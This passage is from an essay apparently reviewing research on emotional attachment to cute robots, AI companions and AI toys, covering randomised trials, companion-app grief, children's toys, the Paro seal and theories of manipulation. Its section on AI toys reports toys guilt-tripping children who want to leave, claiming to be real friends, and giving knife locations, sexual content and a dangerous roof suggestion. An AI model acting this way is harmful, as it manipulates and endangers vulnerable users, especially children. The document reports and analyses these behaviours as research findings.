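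### Two trials of warmer chatbots

Randomised trials can show what a design causes because they assign people to different versions at random. Two large trials, each lasting about a month, tested emotional design in general, so we can only infer how their results apply to cute machines.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

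The engaging voice kept people talking longer, for an average of 6.16 minutes a day compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text, but it did not make them more dependent. The table gives regression coefficients for scores at the end of the trial. A negative coefficient means a lower score, which is better.

| Comparison | Who decided | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use | Loneliness (1–4) |
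|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text | Researchers | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Engaging voice rather than text | Researchers | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | Participant | +0.10 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The effects of the voices are tiny, at roughly a tenth of a point or less. The researchers also adjusted them for time spent, so they are not purely the effects of random assignment. The engaging voice led people to spend more time, and more time went with more dependence, so the adjustment may remove part of any harm the voice did. When the effect of each voice was allowed to vary with time spent, the advantages of both voices disappeared among heavier users. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text, so a neutral voice is not necessarily safer.

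The last row of the table has attracted the most concern. People who spent longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. But they chose how long to use it, and only the rows for voices come from random assignment. A bad month could make someone talk more to a chatbot and see less of their friends, even if the chatbot had no effect.

Most participants had little dependence. Their average score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. That was the first measurement, so the researchers would have missed any dependence that formed in the opening days. OpenAI's account of the study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that 2,539 people joined, so fewer than four in ten completed it. It also reports that the increase in dependence was statistically significant among the heaviest users. The engaging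 voice with a free choice of topic was the most common condition in the top tenth, which hints that the design may matter most for a small group who take to it.

Everyone in the MIT trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising, but the season or holidays could have caused both.

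The other trial varied warmth more precisely. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, worked with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal workings researchers can alter. They found a direction in the model's internal activity, called a steering vector, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They then added more or less of it while the model was running:

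new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

At λ = +1 the model joked, described its own feelings and experiences, and showed personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings between these extremes, and each person talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The warmer settings (λ above 0) increased sadness at the end of conversations by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the colder ones (λ below 0). They also made people 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Both effects were largest at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the warmth that had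 the largest effects.

People enjoyed the warmer versions less as the month went on. They rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Meanwhile, their sadness at stopping increased. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less.

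They classified each participant by whether these two feelings rose or fell over the month. In 23.0% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, and the researchers treat this as a signal of dependency formation. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person showed the pattern. This "number needed to harm" is 1 divided by the difference in risk. The reported odds ratio of 1.28 would fit risks of about 25.0% and 20.7%:

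1 / (0.250 − 0.207) ≈ 23

By these figures, about a fifth of the people who talked to a cold, formal chatbot also showed the pattern, so warmth cannot explain most of it. Some ratings will drift by chance, which would put a few people in every category. The increase in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when everyone knew the conversations were about to end. The risk was higher when people discussed emotional topics with a warm model, with one additional person affected for every 11.

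The study also included a behavioural test. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a parallel study who had talked to the AI only once. But the share who said goodbye did not differ overall between the warmer and colder versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

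Making the model warmer had no detectable effect on mental health. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects in either direction. Under the definition used here, sadness at parting and a wish for more count as dependence only if they come with loss of control or harm. A month of ten-minute conversations may be too short for harm to appear.

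*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longer study of people who had chosen their companions, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and less contact with other people seemed to account for the link. This result is more worrying than either trial's and covers a more realistic period, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use the app, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return. Of those who did, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether, so they could evidently give them up.

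### Relief from loneliness

Other experiments found that companions help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and three colleagues, reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an ordinary AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. When people used the companion every day for a week, they felt better each time, but the improvements did not build up.

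De Freitas also describes a six-week 2026 trial in which students who used a wellness companion became less lonely than students without the app, and felt more connected to their university. The comparison group received nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from having a daily activity or expecting to improve. In a stricter experiment, also from 2026, people texted either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen student every day. Texting the student reduced loneliness more, although the pairs of students had first met briefly in person.

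These results are compatible with the finding that heavy users are lonelier. Lonely people have more reason to seek out a companion. In a survey of student Replika users that De Freitas cites, 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. A conversation could make each of them feel better for an evening while they remained lonelier than their classmates.

Relief from loneliness can also keep someone coming back. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. Whether such people are worse off depends on what they would otherwise be doing. If they would otherwise spend the evening with friends, they lose that time together, and a loneliness score taken straight after a chat won't measure the loss. The *International AI Safety Report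 2026* (2026) concludes that the effects of companions seem to depend on the user, the design and the pattern of use.

Much of this may not apply to a furry robot. De Freitas and colleagues found that chatbot companions reduced loneliness mainly by making people feel heard. A robot like Moflin squeaks and wriggles but can't reply to what its owner says. It may comfort people through touch or by giving them something to look after, but the chatbot experiments did not test that.

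### Living with a cute robot

Many owners lose interest in a robot before dependence could become a problem. *Exploring Children's Preferences for Taking Care of a Social Robot* (2022) cites research in which most people stopped using social robots within six months. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families used a home robot less as the novelty wore off, and its jokes and dances lost their appeal faster than its main learning activities did.

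Some people keep a robot at home after they stop using it for its original purpose. *The robot that stayed* is a follow-up study of families whose young children had tried a reading robot in 2021. Khan and Blagrove note that 18 of 19 families still had the same robot four years later. Keeping an old robot is a sign of affection, or at least of reluctance to throw it away, but a family that depended on it would presumably do more than keep it.

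An investment report with an unnamed author claims that 90% of Lovot owners still use their robots after three years, which suggests that owners stay interested for much longer. In a smaller study, *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults*, older people who lived alone with a Lovot for seven days described it as company. One said that having "another companion at home makes the home feel livelier". But a week is too short for the novelty of a new robot to wear off.

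*Higher oxytocin concentrations occur in subjects who build affiliative relationships* measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, in people's urine. Owners of the robot Lovot had about twice as much as people without one. But 15 minutes of contact with the robot did not raise the level in either group, so the owners may have had more oxytocin before they bought their robots, perhaps because people with more of it are more likely to want one. Even if living with the robot did raise oxytocin, that would be a sign of bonding, which is part of healthy relationships as well as dependent ones.

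A comparison with real dogs suggests that people usually become less attached to robot pets. In *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, participants lived with a dog and with Sony's Aibo, for about a month each according to Khan and Blagrove. They reported an attachment to the dog that was stronger by about one standard deviation, although the main statistical model did not detect this difference. In 79% of 38 responses, people said that robot dogs would not be as good companions as real ones. The study had only 19 participants, and they had not chosen to buy an Aibo, so devoted owners may feel differently.

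In Casio's *bring comfort and joy to your everyday life*, the owner of a Moflin robot called Kiro describes getting "quite restless" when working late, and hurrying to finish and go home to it. When Kiro went away for repair, the owner felt worried and helpless, and was glad to have a second Moflin, Oden, for comfort. This distress at separation might look like withdrawal on a questionnaire. But the owner also met other owners through Kiro, and bought Oden because gathering with them was fun. Casio published the interview to sell Moflins, and evidently expected customers to find the restlessness appealing.

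Casio also asked psychologists at Keio University to assess Moflin. A press release republished by Washinmura, *Keio University and Casio Conduct Psychological Advisory on AI Pet Robot 'Moflin'* (2026), suggests that Moflin's round shape may arouse protective instincts and that affection for it may lead to emotional stability. The psychologists inferred how owners might feel from existing knowledge, so their assessment is not evidence that owners became more stable or more dependent.

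Protective feelings are central to De Freitas's explanation of why people find it hard to leave an AI companion. Psychologists distinguish the attachment system, which leads people to seek comfort, from the caregiving system, which leads them to give it. A companion that seems distressed may engage both, so leaving it means losing a source of comfort and abandoning something in need. De Freitas suggests that people might then give the machine some of the care they would otherwise give to other people.

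This explanation would fit AI pets even better than chatbots, since owners interact with an AI pet mainly by caring for it. But it is still a hypothesis, and in De Freitas's earlier experiments on farewells, guilt did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas predicts that needy messages will make people stay longer as they grow more attached, and that people who feel more responsible for an AI will have less human contact, even after researchers account for comfort-seeking. A study of Moflin or Ropet owners could test both predictions.

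*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a home robot gets in the way of human contact. The trial involved 40 autistic children aged five to nine who were already familiar with a commercial robot called Qrobot. They were randomly assigned either to keep the robot at home for eight weeks or to have it removed. Children who kept it became less anxious, but those who lost it improved more in social motivation, in understanding emotions, and in empathy towards carers and other children.

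Because the trial assigned families at random, this is better evidence of displacement than any survey of heavy users. The robot calmed the children but may have given them less reason to practise with people. However, the researchers did not record how the children spent their time. The children may have benefited because their parents played with them more when the robot was absent. The trial was also small, concerned a particular group of children and did not vary how cute the robot was.

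### When the company switches it off

Researchers can hardly take away someone's beloved robot for good to study how the owner reacts, but owners lose their robots when companies end support or go out of business. Sony released the original Aibo in 1999, stopped making it in 2006 and ended repairs in 2014. Some owners then held Buddhist memorial services for robots that no longer worked, as *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships* recounts.

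Some Aibo owners paid independent repairers to keep their own robot running when they could have bought a newer one. Khan and Blagrove consider this some of the best evidence that people bond with one particular machine. Owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner not designed to be cute, behaved similarly. The Next Web's *Why being cute improves a robot's functions* (2018) quotes the Yale roboticist Brian Scassellati, who recalled that when the maker offered customers a new Roomba in place of a broken one, many wanted their own back.

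The Aibo owners who repaired or mourned their robots are a self-selected group, however. Owners who put theirs in a cupboard left no record, so nobody knows what share of owners felt a serious loss. Spending money on an old robot also doesn't show that its owner was unable to cope without it, since people restore old cars at great expense too.

Moxie, a talking robot for children, and Jibo failed more abruptly because they relied on online services from companies that closed. Owners shared videos of sad farewells, which show that the distress was real but not how long it lasted or whether it disrupted other parts of family life.

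The best-studied loss among users of AI companions involved Replika, a chatbot with no cute body. In early 2023 the company removed erotic roleplay, which paying users had enjoyed with their companions. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) describes how a chatbot that used to respond in kind to erotic messages now answered, "let's change the subject". The paper treats the change as a natural experiment because the company imposed it on everyone at once.

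De Freitas reports that Reddit posts by Replika users became sadder after the change and contained more language suggesting poor mental health. The reaction was stronger than when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5, and in both cases people who described the chatbot as a partner reacted most strongly. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and only a pet ranked higher. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and the survey measured expected rather than actual grief. But it did distinguish mourning from ordinary disappointment, which was not noticeably higher for Replika than for other products.

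The change at OpenAI also caused grief. One user quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) wrote, "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5." People can therefore mourn a chatbot that has no face, fur or cute sounds. A cute body might make the loss worse, but removing every cute feature from a companion wouldn't necessarily prevent grief.

Grief is good evidence of attachment, because people rarely mourn what they don't care about, but it is weaker evidence of dependence. People also grieve for dogs and grandparents they loved in a healthy way. An experimenter would also have to separate grief from annoyance because, as Khan and Blagrove point out, a companion that stops responding is also a broken product.

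*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over more than a year, during a lonely and stressful period. When an update made the chatbot more distant, the user felt rejected, grieved for a "virtual companion" and then left the chatbot entirely. The attachment was intense, and the long reliance may well have done harm, but the user was able to stop.

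To show dependence, researchers would need to know what happened before and after the loss. Signs would include failed attempts to cut down, friendships that faded while the machine still worked, or trouble sleeping and coping for months after it was gone. Surveys could miss some of this. Khan and Blagrove suggest that a person's body may come to rely on a companion's presence without the person noticing, though no one has yet demonstrated this with a robot. They also warn that people may hide their grief for a machine because they expect others to laugh at it.

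## Are children and people with dementia at greater risk?

An adult who buys a Moflin knows it is a machine, even if they become fond of it. A four-year-old may not be sure whether it is alive, and a person with dementia may take it for a real animal. Someone who thinks it is suffering could be more affected by its whimper than an owner who is playing along. Young children and people with dementia also rely on others to choose the device, set limits on its use and notice when something goes wrong.

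These are good reasons to expect greater risk, but researchers have rarely made the comparison needed to confirm it, such as testing how the same machine affects five-year-olds and adults. Most of the evidence shows how one group responds to a robot over a few minutes or weeks, or what a toy says to an adult who is testing it.

### What children believe about robots

Young children often say that a robot dog has feelings, but they say much the same of a stuffed one. In *Robotic pets in the lives of preschool children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2006) let 80 preschoolers play with Sony's Aibo and a stuffed dog, then asked about each. About as many children attributed life and mental states to Aibo as to the stuffed dog. But they more often flinched from Aibo or tried to get it to respond, and more often hit the stuffed dog or moved it by hand. A child who says a toy is sad may be pretending,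 so the child's behaviour is a better guide to what they expect of it.

AI toys can also answer questions about themselves. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes two sessions in which eight children aged 6 to 11 played with three Curio soft toys: a robot called Gabbo, an alien called Grem and a rocket called Grok. The children asked the toys questions they might ask a new classmate, such as their birthdays and favourite colours. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and one girl hugged it. She was also disappointed to learn that Gabbo had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to the children at any time.

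The children also had doubts. One found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12", and several gave the toys harder and harder sums and cheered when the toys got them wrong. Children of this age can evidently treat a toy as a social being while still investigating what it is.

### A robot that asks for help

*Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on neediness and children. In the study, 100 children aged 6 to 10 in the Chicago area each took turns with a robot called Misty at a tablet game about digging for gold. During the game, Misty said twice that its camera had stopped working and twice that it didn't know which square to pick.

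The researchers randomly assigned each child to one of four versions of the robot. Two versions asked the child for help and two made a guess. Within each pair, one robot described the problem in a neutral voice, while the other said it felt scared or stressed and changed its eyes and voice to match. An experimenter then asked the children how close they felt to the robot and how much they trusted it, and scored their answers from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

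Children trusted a robot that asked for help more than one that didn't, by 2.72 to 2.43, whether or not it expressed emotion. Closeness depended on both the request and the emotion:

| Average closeness (0–3) | Robot asked for help | Robot did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 2.56 | 2.06 |
| Neutral | 2.32 | 2.40 |

Asking for help raised closeness by half a point when the robot said it was frightened, and made no detectable difference when it was neutral. The gap between the two effects is

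(2.56 − 2.06) − (2.32 − 2.40) = 0.58

Children were also more eager to play again with the emotional robot that asked for help (2.60) than with the emotional robot that didn't ask (1.92) or the neutral robot that did (2.04). Expressing fear without asking for help brought the robot little benefit. Flanagan and colleagues compare this to a person who constantly complains but never seeks support. For designers, a display of distress seems to work best when it gives the child something to do.

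The result complicates the idea that children are at risk because they think machines have feelings, since a plea can apparently make a child feel closer to a robot without convincing the child that it suffers. Most of the children thought the robot could think, and some thought it had emotions. These beliefs generally weakened with age but did not differ between the four versions. Almost all the children who heard an emotional request gave advice about the game, while only about half offered comfort, such as telling the robot to take a deep breath.

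Adults reacted differently to Jessie, the chatbot whose needy farewells made them want to drop the app. This may be because children are more receptive to neediness, or because Misty asked for help with a problem the child could solve, while Jessie begged people not to leave. Younger children in Flanagan's experiment felt closer to the robot than older ones, which somewhat supports the idea that vulnerability declines with age.

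The experiment measured no harm. The children spent about 15 minutes with the robot and felt closer to their friends than to it. Those whose robot had asked for help were no more likely to mind its being replaced. Flanagan's team hopes that requests for help could keep pupils interested in educational robots. Such requests could also keep a child interested in a toy with a monthly subscription. The experiment varied the robot's words and expressions, but not how cute it looked.

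### When a child wants to stop

Researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tried saying goodbye to three AI toys. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) report in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that the strongest reactions came from Miko 3, a small wheeled robot whose maker recommends it for ages 5 to 10. When a tester asked whether they could go, the robot put on a scared expression and moved its body as if shaking its head. When another asked how it would feel if they left, it said it would be "very sad". It started a nursery-rhyme video when the tester said they wanted to play with friends.

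When the tester wanted to leave, Grok, which Curio sells for ages 3 to 12, sometimes responded cheerfully and sometimes said, "Oh, no. Bummer," and suggested another activity. Kumma, a teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy, said that leaving was fine and that it would be there later.

Murray and colleagues call their examples a sample, because the toys gave different answers to the same question. They did not count how often each toy objected, so their results can't be compared with De Freitas's figures for companion apps. They were unsure whether Miko's maker intended the video to draw children back in, though they thought it could easily have that effect. Miko 3 more obviously encouraged daily use with a bonus of virtual gems that children could exchange for stickers. It also suggested what to say next, and some suggestions opened content that required a paid subscription.

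Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, found similar behaviour when it tested Grem, Miko 3 and a plush dinosaur called Bondu on accounts set to ages 6 to 13 (*AI Risk Assessment*, 2026). Bondu sent several follow-up messages when a tester using an account for a six-year-old ignored it. When asked about overuse, it replied, "I'm real as your friend." When a tester told Miko 3 that they loved it, it said their chats made it happy. Some toys advertised as constant companions allowed only 30 free hours a month, so a child could become attached to a toy that then stopped talking until a parent paid.

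The testers were adults acting as children, and a real child might have ignored these lines or found them funny. In Dangol's sessions, the children had a more basic problem, which was getting the toys to stop. The toys shut down only if someone said "go to sleep". One boy tried "go to bed" and other versions, and complained afterwards that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Other children shouted at a toy or banged its head to stop a song they disliked.

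The toys in Dangol and colleagues' study kept talking because they handled ordinary language badly, although a company that cared about letting children leave could have tested for this. The researchers did not find that affection kept children playing against their will. Two boys noticed that a toy kept directing them to its phone app and called this "advertising".

### Love, sadness and matches

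Younger children can be openly affectionate towards AI toys. Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge filmed 14 children playing with one such toy, Gabbo, at London children's centres, and published their first report in March 2026. The university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes children who hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it. In *A super-duper awesome pet*, a paper on three- to five-year-olds' play with an AI toy, the children were curious about what the toy could perceive and wanted other people to join in.

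Gabbo sometimes responded coldly. When a five-year-old said, "I love you," it asked the child to follow "the guidelines provided". It misheard a three-year-old who said, "I'm sad," and replied that it was a happy little bot and wanted to keep the fun going. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. Several children became visibly frustrated when it seemed not to listen.

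Designers face a dilemma over how a toy should respond when someone expresses affection for it. Miko 3 returned a tester's affection, encouraging an attachment that the robot cannot share, while Gabbo rebuffed a child who had expressed warmth. It might be better for the toy to give a friendly reply, make clear that it is a toy, and quickly involve an adult. Goodacre worries that children may tell a toy about feelings they would otherwise share with a grown-up, and get no comfort from either. The films show inadequate replies, but they do not show that the children confided less in their parents afterwards.

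In the most alarming product tests, toys gave dangerous or sexual information. In 2025, Kumma told Murray's team where to find knives, pills and matches, and discussed sex in detail during conversations of up to an hour. The researchers accepted that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions, but were surprised by how readily the bear introduced sexual ideas of its own. In Common Sense Media's tests, when a supposed eight-year-old expressed a liking for jumping from high places, Miko 3 suggested a roof or a window and added a reminder to be safe.

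Common Sense Media rated 27% of the toys' answers as unsuitable for children. In a poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, and Common Sense Media concludes from the difference that the true rate is much higher. But both figures could be accurate, because the 27% is a share of answers, some of them to questions meant to expose weaknesses, while the 4% is a share of parents. A better reason to distrust the 4% is that another third of the parents did not know whether their child's toy had said anything inappropriate.

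Manufacturers have responded with varying success. Curio told Education Week that its products put parents' permission and control "at the center" (*'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'*, 2026). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys after PIRG's first tests and, as The National (2025) reported, changed Kumma after an internal safety audit. Miko's chief executive denied any leak of user data after senators found the toy's audio replies online, according to 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026).

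PIRG tested seven toys in November 2026 and found that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two others failed. GoLabs's stuffed panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. Alilo's plastic bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the 2025 tests.

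Kumma's improvement suggests that companies can fix much of this without making toys less cute. A plain plastic box running the same software would presumably give the same answers. A teddy bear's looks matter because they may persuade parents that it is safe for a small child, but none of these tests measured that.

### Possible benefits for children

*Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a study of early-years staff's views, reports that some of them think talking toys could eventually help with language. Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge project also thought the toys might develop children's communication skills. Some evidence from other software supports this. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which an AI chatbot improved results in primary-school classes in English as a foreign language, but they add that such uses need specialised systems, and today's toys contain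 general-purpose chatbots.

A robot can also be a less intimidating audience than a person. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) quotes the surgeon Dana Suskind on studies in which children anxious about reading found it easier with a social robot. Suskind adds that children still have to learn to read in front of people. The trial by Meng and colleagues lends some support to her warning, since the autistic children in it made more social progress without their home robot.

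Current toys seem poorly suited to teaching social skills. Gabbo mistook parents' voices for the child's and worked poorly when several people played together. Common Sense Media found that toys could spark curiosity, tell personalised stories and handle simple requests when their speech recognition worked, but that it often failed. A parent who joins in could turn some of these failures into conversation, for example by asking the child why the toy misunderstood.

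### Predictions about development

Critics worry most about long-term effects. Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay, quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), predicts that AI toys will create false trust and friendship and replace time with people. Common Sense Media argues that children learn to compromise and cope with disappointment through friction with others, and that a toy that always agrees may make real friends seem difficult. It advises against AI toys for children aged five and under.

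These are predictions from theories of child development. They are plausible, since small children learn a great deal by playing and talking with people, but nobody has yet followed children who grew up with AI toys. *A scoping review of children’s play with GenAI toys* began with 346 search results and found only seven relevant studies of toys for children aged five and under, with little or no evidence on education, development, mental health or privacy. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) describes research in which some teenagers' playful use of companion chatbots became strong attachment and overuse, but warns against applying this directly to younger children.

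In the Cambridge and Washington studies, children's toys sometimes did not respond to them, would not play pretend and kept talking when told to stop. Researchers have therefore observed mild, brief harms from frustration and clumsy replies to children's feelings. Another observed harm is children's distress when the company behind the robot Moxie closed. The predicted harm from an endlessly agreeable companion would become more likely as the toys improve, because a toy that understood a three-year-old perfectly would be much harder to stop playing with.

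Hugs and declarations of love are not harmful in themselves. Children also love teddy bears, and Goodacre points out that the children in the films may just have had vivid imaginations. But an AI toy supplies its side of the conversation, which a child with a teddy bear has to invent. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) bases its objection on the rule that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". If AI toys do weaken pretend play, an experiment could detect that much sooner than any effect on friendship, for instance by comparing the stories children make up with a talking bear and with the same bear switched off.

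### Paro, the robot seal

Researchers have run such a comparison with people who have dementia, using Paro, a furry robot baby harp seal that the Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata began developing in 1993. Paro has large dark eyes, moves its head and flippers, and cries like a seal pup when someone strokes or speaks to it. It recharges through a plug shaped like a baby's dummy. Most people have never held a seal, so they can't compare Paro with the real animal as easily as they could a robot cat.

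The largest randomised trial took place in 28 Australian care homes with 415 residents who had dementia. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) assigned homes to use Paro, to use the same seal with its robotic functions turned off, or to continue with usual care. Residents in the first two groups each had a seal to themselves for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks, a total of seven and a half hours.

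The researchers filmed the residents and scored their behaviour. Residents with the working robot seal, Paro, looked at it and talked to it more than those with the switched-off seal. Compared with usual care, Paro also increased signs of pleasure and reduced agitation, such as restlessness and repeated shouting. But it was not detectably better than the switched-off seal for mood or agitation. The three groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire.

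The films and the questionnaire may conflict because Paro soothes people while they hold it but has little effect on the rest of their week. Alternatively, the film scores may be biased, because anyone scoring a film can see whether the resident has a seal. In either case, the trial is weak evidence that Paro treats agitation and better evidence that it is an enjoyable activity.

The robot and plush seals had the same fur, eyes and weight, but only the robot moved and cried. Comparing them therefore also helps separate the effects of a cute body from those of movement and sound. Movement and sound held residents' attention, while the soft, cute body may have been enough for most of the comfort. The trial had no plain object for comparison, so the comfort could also have come from having something to hold. Mervin and colleagues (2018) analysed the trial's costs and found that the plush seal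 was marginally better value than the robot.

Reviews that combine several trials disagree on whether social robots reduce agitation. *The Effectiveness of Social Robots for Older Adults* (Pu, Moyle and colleagues, 2019) found 11 randomised trials and pooled nine. The pooled results leaned towards less agitation and anxiety but were not statistically significant. *Pet robot intervention for people with dementia* (Leng, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found reductions in agitation and depression, but no improvement in cognition or quality of life. Because the result depends on which trials are included, the average benefit is probably small.

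Average results may not show that some people dislike the robot. In a further analysis of the Australian trial, Jones and colleagues (2018) found that residents with severe agitation responded less well, and recommended Paro for people with mild or moderate agitation. Staff can see this kind of poor response and take the robot away.

### Is it wrong to let someone believe the seal is real?

The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow object to robot companions even when residents enjoy them (*In the hands of machines?*, 2006). They argue that a robot cannot care about anyone, so a person who feels loved by one is mistaken. They also hold that people want to be loved and to have friends, and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they were loved or had friends. On this view, comfort based on a delusion is no real benefit, and those who provide a robot hoping to create that delusion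 are deceiving someone in their care.

Critics have questioned both claims that the argument relies on. The first is that the comfort depends on a false belief. Replying to an earlier version of the argument, Russell Blackford (2012) wrote in *Robots and reality* that people can enjoy a robot pet without being deluded about it. Some people with dementia seem to do so, such as the two who noticed that the robot baby HIRO had no face but played along anyway. But an observer cannot easily tell whether someone who comforts a robot baby is pretending, mistaken or moving between the two.

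The other claim is that pleasant feelings do not count when their cause is an illusion. This is more convincing as a judgment about a whole life than about a short period of distress. Someone who is frightened and cannot remember why is still suffering, and relief from that fear is worth having whatever brings it about. The Sparrows' view is stronger on friendship, because a resident's belief that a robot seal loves them does not give them a friend.

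Defenders of robot therapy add that families and staff can consent on a resident's behalf and supervise the sessions. They can judge whether the person would once have found Paro, the robot seal, charming or humiliating, and stop if it causes distress. But a resident may still falsely believe the seal is alive even if a relative has consented to its use, and a busy care home has its own reasons to like anything that keeps residents quiet. Staff can avoid the most obvious deception by introducing Paro as a robot and answering honestly if someone asks whether it is alive.

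In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey accept that robot pets may deceive or infantilize old people, but weigh this against possible benefits, such as giving residents something to talk about with one another. Much then depends on whether a robot encourages human contact or replaces it.

The Sparrows predicted that robots would reduce older people's human contact, and considered this one of the gravest dangers. The Australian trial measured engagement, mood and agitation, so it cannot show whether this happens. A care home could investigate fairly cheaply by recording how many minutes staff and visitors spend with each resident before and after the seal arrives.

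## When does cute design become manipulation?

So far, manipulation has meant influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness in it. Philosophers often defend these as separate definitions, and some cute machines count as manipulative under one but not the other. Three designs are useful test cases: a robot vacuum cleaner that chirps plaintively when it gets stuck, a learning app whose mascot looks hurt when someone skips a day, and a plush companion that pleads when its owner switches it off.

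### Influence that people don't notice

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence over another person's decisions. It contrasts manipulation with persuasion and coercion, using the example of a car dealer who wants the sales team to work late. The dealer can persuade them with arguments about commission or an offer of overtime pay, or coerce them by threatening their jobs. Either way, the staff know what is happening and decide with that knowledge, whereas people under a hidden influence act on someone else's reasons while believing the decision is their own.

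On this account, manipulation can even lead to a better choice. Suppose someone who loves martinis shouldn't drink. Susser and colleagues don't count it as manipulation when friends openly tempt this person by parading martinis in front of them. But friends who secretly plan to keep the person sober by posting articles about the calories in alcohol are manipulating them, even though the person would agree that staying sober is wiser.

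People can see a robot's cute face, but it can affect them before they think about it. The Next Web quotes the roboticist Brian Scassellati as saying that if designers have done their job, "you don't have to think how to respond". This doesn't by itself make a cute robot a hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense, because they don't require people to understand the psychology behind an influence. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can easily tell why it is there and roughly how it works. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers.

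By this test, a cue is not manipulative just because it works quickly. An owner can guess that Casio gave Moflin fur to make it pleasant to stroke, but would probably not guess that a company had tried several whimpers and kept the one that led to the fewest cancelled subscriptions.

Susser and colleagues worry more about influence that exploits a vulnerability and targets particular people. Their clearest example is a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017, about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or like a "failure". Facebook said the tools were not for targeting advertisements. A robot's big eyes are the same for every buyer, but a companion robot that learned when its owner was lonely and whimpered at those times would be targeting that owner.

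Open pressure is the main difficulty for this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, points out that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are obvious, yet people ordinarily call them manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who knows about a guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration. In their view, someone who cannot resist it has been coerced, and someone who could resist but gives in has acted on a bad reason. That seems too simple for companion apps, where some users notice a manipulative farewell and stay anyway.

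### Influence that gets round reason

Other philosophers describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover hypnosis or an imaginary subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking. Cute design almost never bypasses reason this completely, since someone who coos at a robot in a shop still has to decide whether to pay for it.

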